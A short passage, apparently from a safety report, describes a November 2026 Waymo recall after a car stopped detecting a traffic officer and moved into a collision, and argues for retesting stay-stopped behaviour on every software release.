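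The second recall of November 2026 is the most relevant to unexpected people. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something then briefly hid the officer from the car, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Apparently, when the car could no longer detect the officer, it responded as if the officer had gone, much as Zoox's software did with people lying beside its vehicles.

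Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, so it is too early to know whether that repair will last. A later release could undo it. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users, and this disrupted a response to school buses that had worked before. Developers should rerun their tests of whether a car stays stopped, including those with a dummy under the car, on every new release, even when engineers believe they haven't changed that behaviour.
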